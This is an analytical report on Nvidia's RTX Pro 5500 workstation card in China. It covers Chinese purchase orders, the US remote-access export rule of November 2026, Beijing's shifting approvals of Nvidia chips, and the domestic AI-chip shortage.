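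The December samples won't settle the question, because officials could let a few hundred cards through customs for testing without having decided about the rest. A commercial batch clearing mainland customs would be much better evidence, and that could happen in January at the earliest.

### Weimob's 5,000 cards

Weimob, a Chinese company that provides online-shop and marketing software to merchants, plans to buy about 5,000 of the cards and build its own computing cluster, according to The News International's *China's Weimob turns to Nvidia RTX PRO 5500 for AI GPU cluster* (2026). It intends to use the cluster to generate images and short marketing videos for those merchants, and to rent out spare capacity to other companies through a Shanghai subsidiary.

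This kind of work suits the card. A video generator with 14 billion parameters, for example, takes up 28 GB at 16 bits per parameter, so it fits on one card with plenty of memory left for the video. Weimob could run thousands of separate copies, and the slow links between cards would hardly matter.

Weimob's 5,000 cards would cost $57 million at the price that the largest buyers agreed to, and would fill 625 eight-card servers. The order is tiny compared with ByteDance's, but it equals 8% of the 60,000 cards expected in the first few months. Weimob's order and the 20,000 cards that Tansun Technology agreed to buy in October together equal more than 40%. If Nvidia filled 1% of every order, Weimob would get 50 cards, enough for six servers. Weimob must therefore be counting on better treatment than the average customer or on a long wait.

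The News International reports that Weimob cautioned that results would depend on chip supply, delivery timelines, deployment progress and market demand. That list does not include Chinese import permission, and the reported version of Tansun's warning to investors doesn't mention it either. Both companies seem to worry more about Nvidia's supply than about Chinese approval. This is modest evidence that buyers outside the largest firms think permission is likely, although "delivery timelines" could include a delay at customs.

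### The American rules of November 2026

On 16 November the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) filed a rule on remote access to advanced chips, which took effect three days later. It is meant to stop Chinese companies from using restricted chips in other countries over a network connection. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. ("Super Intelligence" is the term the US government now uses for AI, following an executive order.)

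Before the new rule, a Chinese company could legally rent chips abroad that it could not import. BIS concluded in 2009 that providing computing power through the cloud was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Wiley. The new rule restricts such rentals by regulating the shipment of chips to the data centres that offer them.

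An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the site will provide a "significant volume" of computing power to certain foreign companies. The rule covers companies headquartered in Macau or in a group of countries under a US arms embargo, which includes China. It also covers foreign subsidiaries whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of these places, so ByteDance can't avoid it by renting through a subsidiary in Singapore. BIS will review applications case by case.

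The rule defines a significant volume as more than 12 million in total processing performance (TPP), BIS's measure for a single chip, summed across the chips that serve these customers. The H200 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H200s, or 95 eight-chip servers. An operator can't avoid the threshold by spreading the chips over several buildings, because BIS counts data centres as a single site if they are networked to work as one, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

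The licence requirement does not apply to commercial recommender systems, such as software that chooses what a shopper or social-media user sees next. This exception could matter a good deal to ByteDance, whose main business is recommending videos. Data centres that already served Chinese customers above the threshold must get a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions", according to the Bureau of Industry and Security.

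The rule also requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States and the exporter meets reporting requirements. BIS chose these countries because it considers them likely places for chips to be diverted. Another part of the rule makes it harder for chip designers in restricted countries to get foreign factories to make their advanced chips. If this slows China's own chip companies, Beijing will have more reason to let Nvidia's cards in.

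### Do the rules reach the RTX Pro 5500?

According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, the rule covers chips that are already on the US control list for advanced computing. The firm's summary does not mention the RTX Pro 5500. A workstation card is on the list if its total processing performance (TPP) is 4,800 or more, but Nvidia has not published the RTX Pro 5500's TPP.

The new rule does not change whether Nvidia needs a US licence to send the card to mainland China. If the card scores below 4,800, the rule does not apply to it. Nvidia can ship it to mainland China without a licence, and a data centre in Malaysia can use it to serve ByteDance. If the card scores 4,800 or more, Nvidia already needed a licence to send it to China before November. The rule would then add a restriction only on overseas data centres, which could use about 1,800 cards for Chinese customers before the restriction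 applied, assuming the card is as fast as the RTX 5090.

The press has not treated the rule as changing the card's export status either. A week after the rule took effect, The News International was still calling the RTX Pro 5500 "export-compliant". News of a ban on a product with $68 billion of orders would probably have come out quickly, though the newspaper's description is not an official ruling.

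The rule is more likely to affect the card indirectly, by increasing demand for it. Leading Chinese AI companies have been looking for ways to use Nvidia's chips outside China, according to ServerNews' *NVIDIA больше не будет продавать Китаю ускорители H200* (2026). Companies that lose access to those chips will need computing power in China, and the February deadline falls as the first commercial deliveries of the RTX Pro 5500 are due. The orders reported in October came before the rule, but some buyers may have anticipated it, since Wiley's lawyers called it "long-awaited".

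The rule might also free some of Nvidia's production capacity if overseas data centres cancel orders. The investment bank Jefferies expects the rule to reduce Nvidia's data-centre revenue next year by $44 billion to $62 billion, ServerNews reports. But Colette Kress, the interim chief executive, said unmet demand for products such as Vera Rubin would make up for any lost sales. If she is right, the freed capacity will go to other data-centre customers rather than to a workstation card for China.

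### Does Nvidia's exit from the H200 market affect the card?

Kress announced on 17 November that Nvidia had stopped shipping "licensed Hopper data centre products" to China. The announcement did not cover the RTX Pro 5500, a Blackwell workstation card that apparently needs no licence. There is no sign that Nvidia has stopped offering the card, and Weimob's plan became public nine days after the announcement.

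Nvidia's forecast of about $130 billion for the quarter to January also excludes data-centre sales to China. That exclusion may not cover the RTX Pro 5500, because Nvidia has traditionally reported workstation cards under professional visualisation, separately from data-centre revenue. But it could count cards that buyers put in servers as data-centre products, and it has not said publicly how it will treat these orders.

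Nvidia's forecast couldn't show much about whether the card is being delivered. The quarter ends on 31 January, so it includes at most one month of commercial deliveries. Even if all 60,000 cards arrived in that month, they would bring in about 0.5% of the forecast revenue.

Later results will be better evidence of whether the cards are being delivered. Nvidia's revenue from everything other than data centres was $8.2 billion in the quarter to October. If Nvidia had kept to September's plan of 500,000 cards a quarter, the Chinese orders alone would have added $5.7 billion to that, or about 70%. At 90,000 cards a quarter, they would add about $1 billion, which would be harder to distinguish from normal swings in gaming sales.

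The reasons behind the H200 decision could still cause problems for the RTX Pro 5500. The H200 arrangement angered American politicians who want to cut China off from advanced AI hardware, according to ServerNews, and they could also object to 6 million workstation cards going into Chinese servers. Morrison Foerster noted predictions that Congress would closely examine the administration's chip policy. Orders on this scale from internet companies also make it harder to argue that the card is a workstation product, and BIS applies stricter tests to chips designed or marketed for data centres.

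Washington could also stop sales of the RTX Pro 5500 without writing a new rule, as it did with the H20 by letter in April 2025. The chip's memory bandwidth is only 2 GB/s below the limit reported then, so even a slightly lower limit would bar it from China.

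## What do the two cases show about how Beijing controls Nvidia purchases?

In September 2025 China's internet regulator told companies to cancel their orders for an Nvidia workstation card, the RTX Pro 6000D. A year later the industry ministry told companies that it intended to approve purchases of the very similar RTX Pro 5500. Beijing did not publish a rule either time. The most likely reason for the change is that Chinese chipmakers could not keep up with demand, although officials have never said so publicly.

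### The refusals of 2025

The H20 was the first chip that Beijing discouraged. Nvidia had designed it to stay within US export limits, but the US government halted exports in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. Within weeks, on 31 July, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the chip. Nvidia denied that its products contain back doors. In August, Bloomberg reported that officials had sent companies notices discouraging the H20, above all for government work. In some of the notices, officials asked why a company needed the H20 when it could buy Chinese chips. They put much the same question to H200 buyers in July 2026.

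Pride may have played a part in Beijing's opposition to the H20. The *Financial Times* reported that Chinese leaders took offence when Howard Lutnick, the US Commerce Secretary, said on television that Washington wanted Chinese developers to get "addicted" to American technology. According to the newspaper's sources, the internet regulator, the planning commission and the industry ministry then discouraged companies from buying the chip.

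The pressure worked without a formal ban. Nvidia sold about $50 million worth of H20s in the quarter to October 2025, down from $4.6 billion in the quarter to April. Slow American licensing explains some of that fall, but Nvidia also told investors that large orders it had expected did not come, partly for geopolitical reasons.

Officials went further with the RTX Pro 6000D. In the week of 15 September 2025, the internet regulator told companies to stop testing the card and cancel existing orders, according to Bloomberg Law's *China Tells Companies to Stop Buying Nvidia Chip With AI Uses* (2025). Several companies had planned to buy tens of thousands of the cards. Bloomberg Law's *China Orders Firms to Stop Buying Nvidia AI Chip, FT Says* (2025) names Alibaba and ByteDance among the companies that received the order. The industry ministry approached the same two companies a year later. Bloomberg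 and the *Financial Times* each had their own sources for the order, so the evidence for it is better than for most of Beijing's decisions on Nvidia.

The *Financial Times* also reported that regulators refused the 6000D because they had concluded that Chinese chips were as good as or better than the Nvidia chips that US rules still allowed. They reached this conclusion after asking Huawei, Cambricon and other Chinese chip designers how their products compared. China also lost little at the time by refusing the 6000D. Reuters found that large buyers had shown only mild interest in it at about 50,000 yuan because they thought it was expensive for what it did.

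### What changed in a year

The RTX Pro 5500 is not much better than the 6000D, but Chinese buyers ordered millions of them and agreed to pay at least 70% more than the 6000D's reported price.

Part of the explanation is that buyers were losing hope of getting a stronger chip, the B30A, a cut-down Blackwell data-centre chip. This explains the companies' enthusiasm better than it explains the officials' change of mind. Still, officials may have found it easier to turn down a weak card while a stronger one seemed possible.

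Relations with Washington explain less about these decisions than their timing suggests. The order against the 6000D came just after American and Chinese negotiators met in Madrid and China's market regulator accused Nvidia of breaking antitrust law. The ministry's signal a year later also came during a period of diplomacy. But the two governments talk so often that almost any decision on chips will fall close to a meeting.

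The biggest change was in the supply of computing power. Regulators had asked in 2025 whether Chinese chips were good enough, but by the summer of 2026 the shortage of them was a more pressing problem. Shi Shenchang, a Shanghai export-control lawyer, told Feng in July that Beijing might allow H200 imports because domestic chips were unlikely to fill the gap in the near term.

### How many chips China makes, and what they cost

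Huawei, the largest Chinese designer of AI chips, disclosed on 17 September 2026 that customers had installed more than 1,000 "supernodes" built from its Ascend 910C processor, according to *华为AI芯片，不够卖了* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site 虎嗅网. A supernode links many processors so that they work as one machine. Huawei's standard version contains 384, so 1,000 of them would hold 384,000 processors. That is many times the number of H200s known to have reached the mainland, though each 910C is weaker.

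Demand grew even faster. *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* (Liang, 2026) reported that the 910C had sold out by late August and that domestic chips could not fully replace the H200. Benjamin Ho, a strategist at the investment bank Maybank, said in an interview for *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) that SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, was running at 98% of capacity in November. He also said that buyers such as DeepSeek faced waits of more than a year for the latest chips.

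China's chip shortage will not end quickly. Yu Chengdong, a senior Huawei executive, has acknowledged that the country's advanced factories cannot make enough chips for both phones and AI, 虎嗅网 reports. Those factories still use an older kind of machine to print circuits because export controls block the newest kind and Chinese versions are still in development. High-bandwidth memory is also scarce, and its rising cost has pushed up the price of finished processors.

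| Chip | Reported price in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei Ascend 950PR | More than 80,000 yuan | Up from about 60,000 yuan at the start of the year |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | More than 250,000 yuan | Up 20% to 50% in two months |
| Cambricon 690 | Not public | Up 20% to 30% in two months |
| Nvidia RTX Pro 5500 | 85,000 to 90,000 yuan | New in September |
| Nvidia H200 | About 181,000 yuan ($27,000), before US duty | Price from December 2025 |

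The figures for the 950DT and the Cambricon chip come from China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026), which summarises a Reuters report of 10 September, about two weeks before news of the ministry's signal. Two smaller rivals, MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX, had raised their prices by similar amounts. More expensive memory caused much of the increase, so the prices don't directly measure the shortage of chips. But sellers can pass on a cost that large only when their customers have few alternatives.

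The 950DT costs about 38% more than the H200, or about 10% more if the H200's buyer also pays the 25% American duty. Huawei announced the 950DT in 2025 with 4 terabytes per second (TB/s) of memory bandwidth, less than the H200's 4.8 TB/s. A Chinese company free to choose would therefore probably buy the H200, which also runs Nvidia's software. If officials allowed unrestricted H200 imports, Huawei could lose some of its most valuable customers as soon as it had spare chips to sell.

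The RTX Pro 5500 is less of a threat to Chinese chipmakers than the H200. Its closest Chinese competitor, Huawei's 950PR, costs slightly less and has a little more bandwidth, 1.6 TB/s against 1.4 TB/s, according to Huawei's announcement. This may have made the Nvidia card easier for Beijing to accept.

Estimates of how much China still depends on Nvidia seem to conflict. Sigrid Wang of Hutong Research, an advisory firm that Kok and colleagues cite, said Nvidia had 55% of China's AI chip market in 2025. Huawei's Xu Zhijun has since said that Ascend had probably overtaken Nvidia, based on the figures available to Huawei, but he gave no market share or method.

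Huawei's figures presumably leave out smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, includes both and estimates that American chips provide about two-thirds of the AI computing capacity available to China, according to EconoTimes' *China Seeks to Push Out Nvidia but Still Needs U.S. AI Chips*. Legal purchases account for 18% of total capacity, smuggling for 22% and overseas rentals for 23%. So Huawei may well lead in legal sales inside China while Chinese companies still do most of their computing on American chips.

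The same article cites an industry estimate that Nvidia will produce about 25 times as much computing capacity this year as Huawei, so 4% of Nvidia's worldwide output would equal all of Huawei's. This gives Beijing a reason to worry about allowing unrestricted Nvidia imports, even during a shortage.

### The two chips side by side

| | H200 | RTX Pro 5500 |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese agencies involved | Industry and commerce ministries, planning commission, customs | Industry ministry; no other agency reported |
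| Form of permission | Conditional licences in January, then leave to import set batches | A stated intention to approve |
| Volume | More than 400,000 approved in January; about 10,000 per company let in | No quota reported; more than 6 million ordered |
| Conditions | Companies state how many chips they need and why; limits on use planned | Companies asked how many and what for; no conditions reported |
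| Place of use | Mostly outside the mainland, with Hong Kong allowed | Not specified |
| Main constraint on delivery | Beijing's limits on imports | Nvidia's production |

Many of the entries for the RTX Pro 5500 are blank or nearly so. Beijing may be treating the card more leniently, or it may have decided fewer of the conditions so far. The H200's conditions took months to become public, and some emerged only when officials were about to let chips in.

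### Why the percentages mislead

Chinese buyers can expect about 1% of the RTX Pro 5500s they ordered, Tom's Hardware reported. The 20,000 H200s that had arrived by August were 5% of the number Beijing approved in January. These percentages aren't directly comparable, because the first is a share of orders and the second is a share of approvals.

But one percentage is a share of orders and the other is a share of approvals. Chinese firms had ordered more than two million H200s in December 2025, and 20,000 is also about 1% of that.

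Total memory bandwidth is a better guide for inference, and it makes the two deliveries look much alike:

20,000 H200s × 4.8 TB/s = 96,000 TB/s

60,000 RTX Pro 5500s × 1.4 TB/s = 84,000 TB/s

The 60,000 cards that Chinese buyers can expect in the first few months would thus provide about 88% as much bandwidth as the 20,000 H200s. The two groups are also similar in computing power. The H200s have a combined total processing performance, the measure used in the US export rules, of about 316 million. The cards' combined figure is about 400 million if they are as fast as the RTX 5090, and less than 290 million if Nvidia has kept them under the licensing threshold.

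These sums treat each chip as if it worked alone, which is roughly true when a model fits on one card. They leave out the H200's faster links between chips, which would let a company train a much larger model on the H200s than on the RTX Pro 5500s. The RTX Pro 5500s would also need up to 36 megawatts, compared with 14 for the H200s.

Beijing's rules on how chips are used also matter. If it enforced its July plan to limit the H200 to training, owners could not benefit from the chip's advantage in inference.

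### Private instructions, small batches

In both cases officials dealt privately with specific companies, either orally or through unpublished documents. After the July report on the H200, a Chinese embassy spokesperson said China's position on American chip exports had been "consistent", according to The Straits Times. By then Beijing had blocked the H200 at customs, conditionally approved it and discouraged it again.

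Asking companies how many chips they want and what for lets officials compare each request with what Huawei is able to supply and refuse the part that a Chinese chip could cover. Approving small batches separately limits the harm from a mistake and allows officials to loosen the limits gradually. Sources hoped they would do so, according to now財經's *中國傳准輝達H200晶片進口 字節騰訊各獲1萬枚*, a Hong Kong summary of the *Financial Times* report.

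Officials can withdraw permission to buy the chips without publishing a rule, because no published rule grants it. They can also deny that a restriction exists, which makes it harder for the United States to challenge it under trade law. The companies have little recourse. The regulator's 2025 order reportedly applied to chips they had already ordered.

The arrangement favours large companies that officials already know. Ho expects Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba to cope best with the shortage, while start-ups such as Moonshot AI and MiniMax will have to rent computing power from their rivals. DeepSeek is the only start-up that press reports have named as having received Beijing's approval for the H200.

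Unpredictable approvals also help Huawei, even when Beijing allows a purchase. Companies plan data centres and software years ahead, and 虎嗅网 argues that one approved shipment is not enough to plan around. Each time a company adapts its models to Huawei's Ascend chips, it has less reason to return to Nvidia. DeepSeek has made adapting easier by releasing software that lets developers use the same programming interface for both companies' chips. Nvidia warned investors in August that its difficulties in China were helping competitors build up customers and developers there. It also said it could hardly offer a competitive data-centre product that both the US and Chinese governments would approve for wide sale.

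The evidence for this method is uneven. It is good for private instructions and questions about quantity, which several news organisations reported from separate sources across both years. The evidence for small batches comes from two *Financial Times* sources and one Reuters source. The evidence for withdrawn permission includes the well-documented 6000D order, but it is unclear whether the companies ever had formal permission to buy that card. It also includes the guidance that made companies pull back from the H200 in the spring of 2026, which only one source described. Nobody has reported a batch, a quota or a reversal for the RTX Pro 5500, so only the questions and the promise fit the pattern.

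### Competing explanations of Beijing's policy

Jeff M. Smith directs the Asian Studies Center at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank. In a 3 December commentary summarised by EconoTimes, he argues that Beijing wants to push Nvidia out of China eventually but needs its chips for now. Huawei wants American chips kept out so that Chinese firms will buy its own, while Tencent, ByteDance and DeepSeek urgently need Nvidia's. Caught between these demands, the government has alternately blocked and allowed imports since mid-2025. On this view, officials allow imports when Chinese chips run short and block them when supply recovers. The analysts whom Feng quoted in July similarly called the limited H200 purchases a "middle-ground solution" that would give domestic chipmakers more time.

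Smith was answering Palmer Luckey, the founder of the American defence company Anduril. Luckey had claimed that Beijing was pleased when Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive because it did not want Nvidia's chips at all. (Nvidia reinstated Huang on 23 November.) Beijing let in tens of thousands of H200s, which counts against Luckey's claim.

The valve explanation fits the change between 2025 and 2026 well. It also fits a *Financial Times* report, cited by Deccan Chronicle, that Beijing preferred to keep H200s outside the mainland to support the growth of domestic chipmakers. It explains the amounts less well, because in November Beijing was still withholding approval for large H200 imports even though Chinese companies were desperate for computing power. Approving the RTX Pro 5500 also conflicts with the plan to reserve inference for Chinese chips. Either officials have given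 up part of that plan, or they think a card with slow links will do Huawei little harm.

Another possibility is that Beijing uses the permissions to bargain with Washington. *What China's rumored limited reopening to Nvidia's H200 implies* (Hsiao, 2026) connects the July plan with the balance between American export leverage and China's push for self-reliance. That is a more cautious claim than saying that Beijing trades permission for concessions. The case for such a trade is weak. Trump's visit to Beijing in May produced no permission for the H200, and neither government has announced a concession in return for the later permissions. Refusing chips is also a damaging way to put pressure on Washington, since much of the harm falls on Chinese companies.

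Disagreement among agencies could also explain some of the reversals. In January two ministries approved H200 purchases while customs had orders to keep the chip out. According to EconoTimes, the *New York Times* has reported that the Ministry of State Security, China's main intelligence agency, helped companies acquire and smuggle advanced chips for at least two years. So one agency was apparently helping to bring in chips that another was stopping at the border.

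That need not mean the agencies were at odds. The government might deliberately let its best AI companies buy Nvidia's chips while keeping the open market for Huawei. Smith finds it hard to believe that smuggling on this scale goes against the Communist Party's wishes. The agencies' positions also seem to shift over time. The industry ministry reportedly helped to discourage the H20 in 2025 and then backed the RTX Pro 5500 in 2026, which suggests that circumstances changed, not that a friendlier agency won. The most direct evidence of a dispute is the single Reuters source who described growing pressure in Beijing in May to block H200 orders.

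Domestic supply therefore explains the most about Beijing's decisions, though slow coordination among agencies plausibly caused some of the delays. Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* relays analysts' forecast that Chinese chips will come to supply 90% of the domestic market. If the forecast is right, this explanation implies that officials will become stricter again as that point approaches.

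The American rule of November 2026 on remote access offers an earlier test, because it reduces the computing power that Chinese companies can rent abroad without increasing the number of chips Huawei can make. China condemned the rule as economic coercion and threatened countermeasures. Beijing can be expected to admit more Nvidia chips now if its approvals depend on the supply of computing power, but to hold them back until Washington gives way if approvals are mainly a bargaining tool.

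The gap to fill is large. According to Kok and colleagues, the Institute for Progress expected before the rule that the overseas capacity open to Chinese firms would grow from the equivalent of about 1 million H100s (the H200's predecessor) at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million at the end of 2027. The first 60,000 RTX Pro 5500s would be equivalent to about 25,000 H100s by memory bandwidth.
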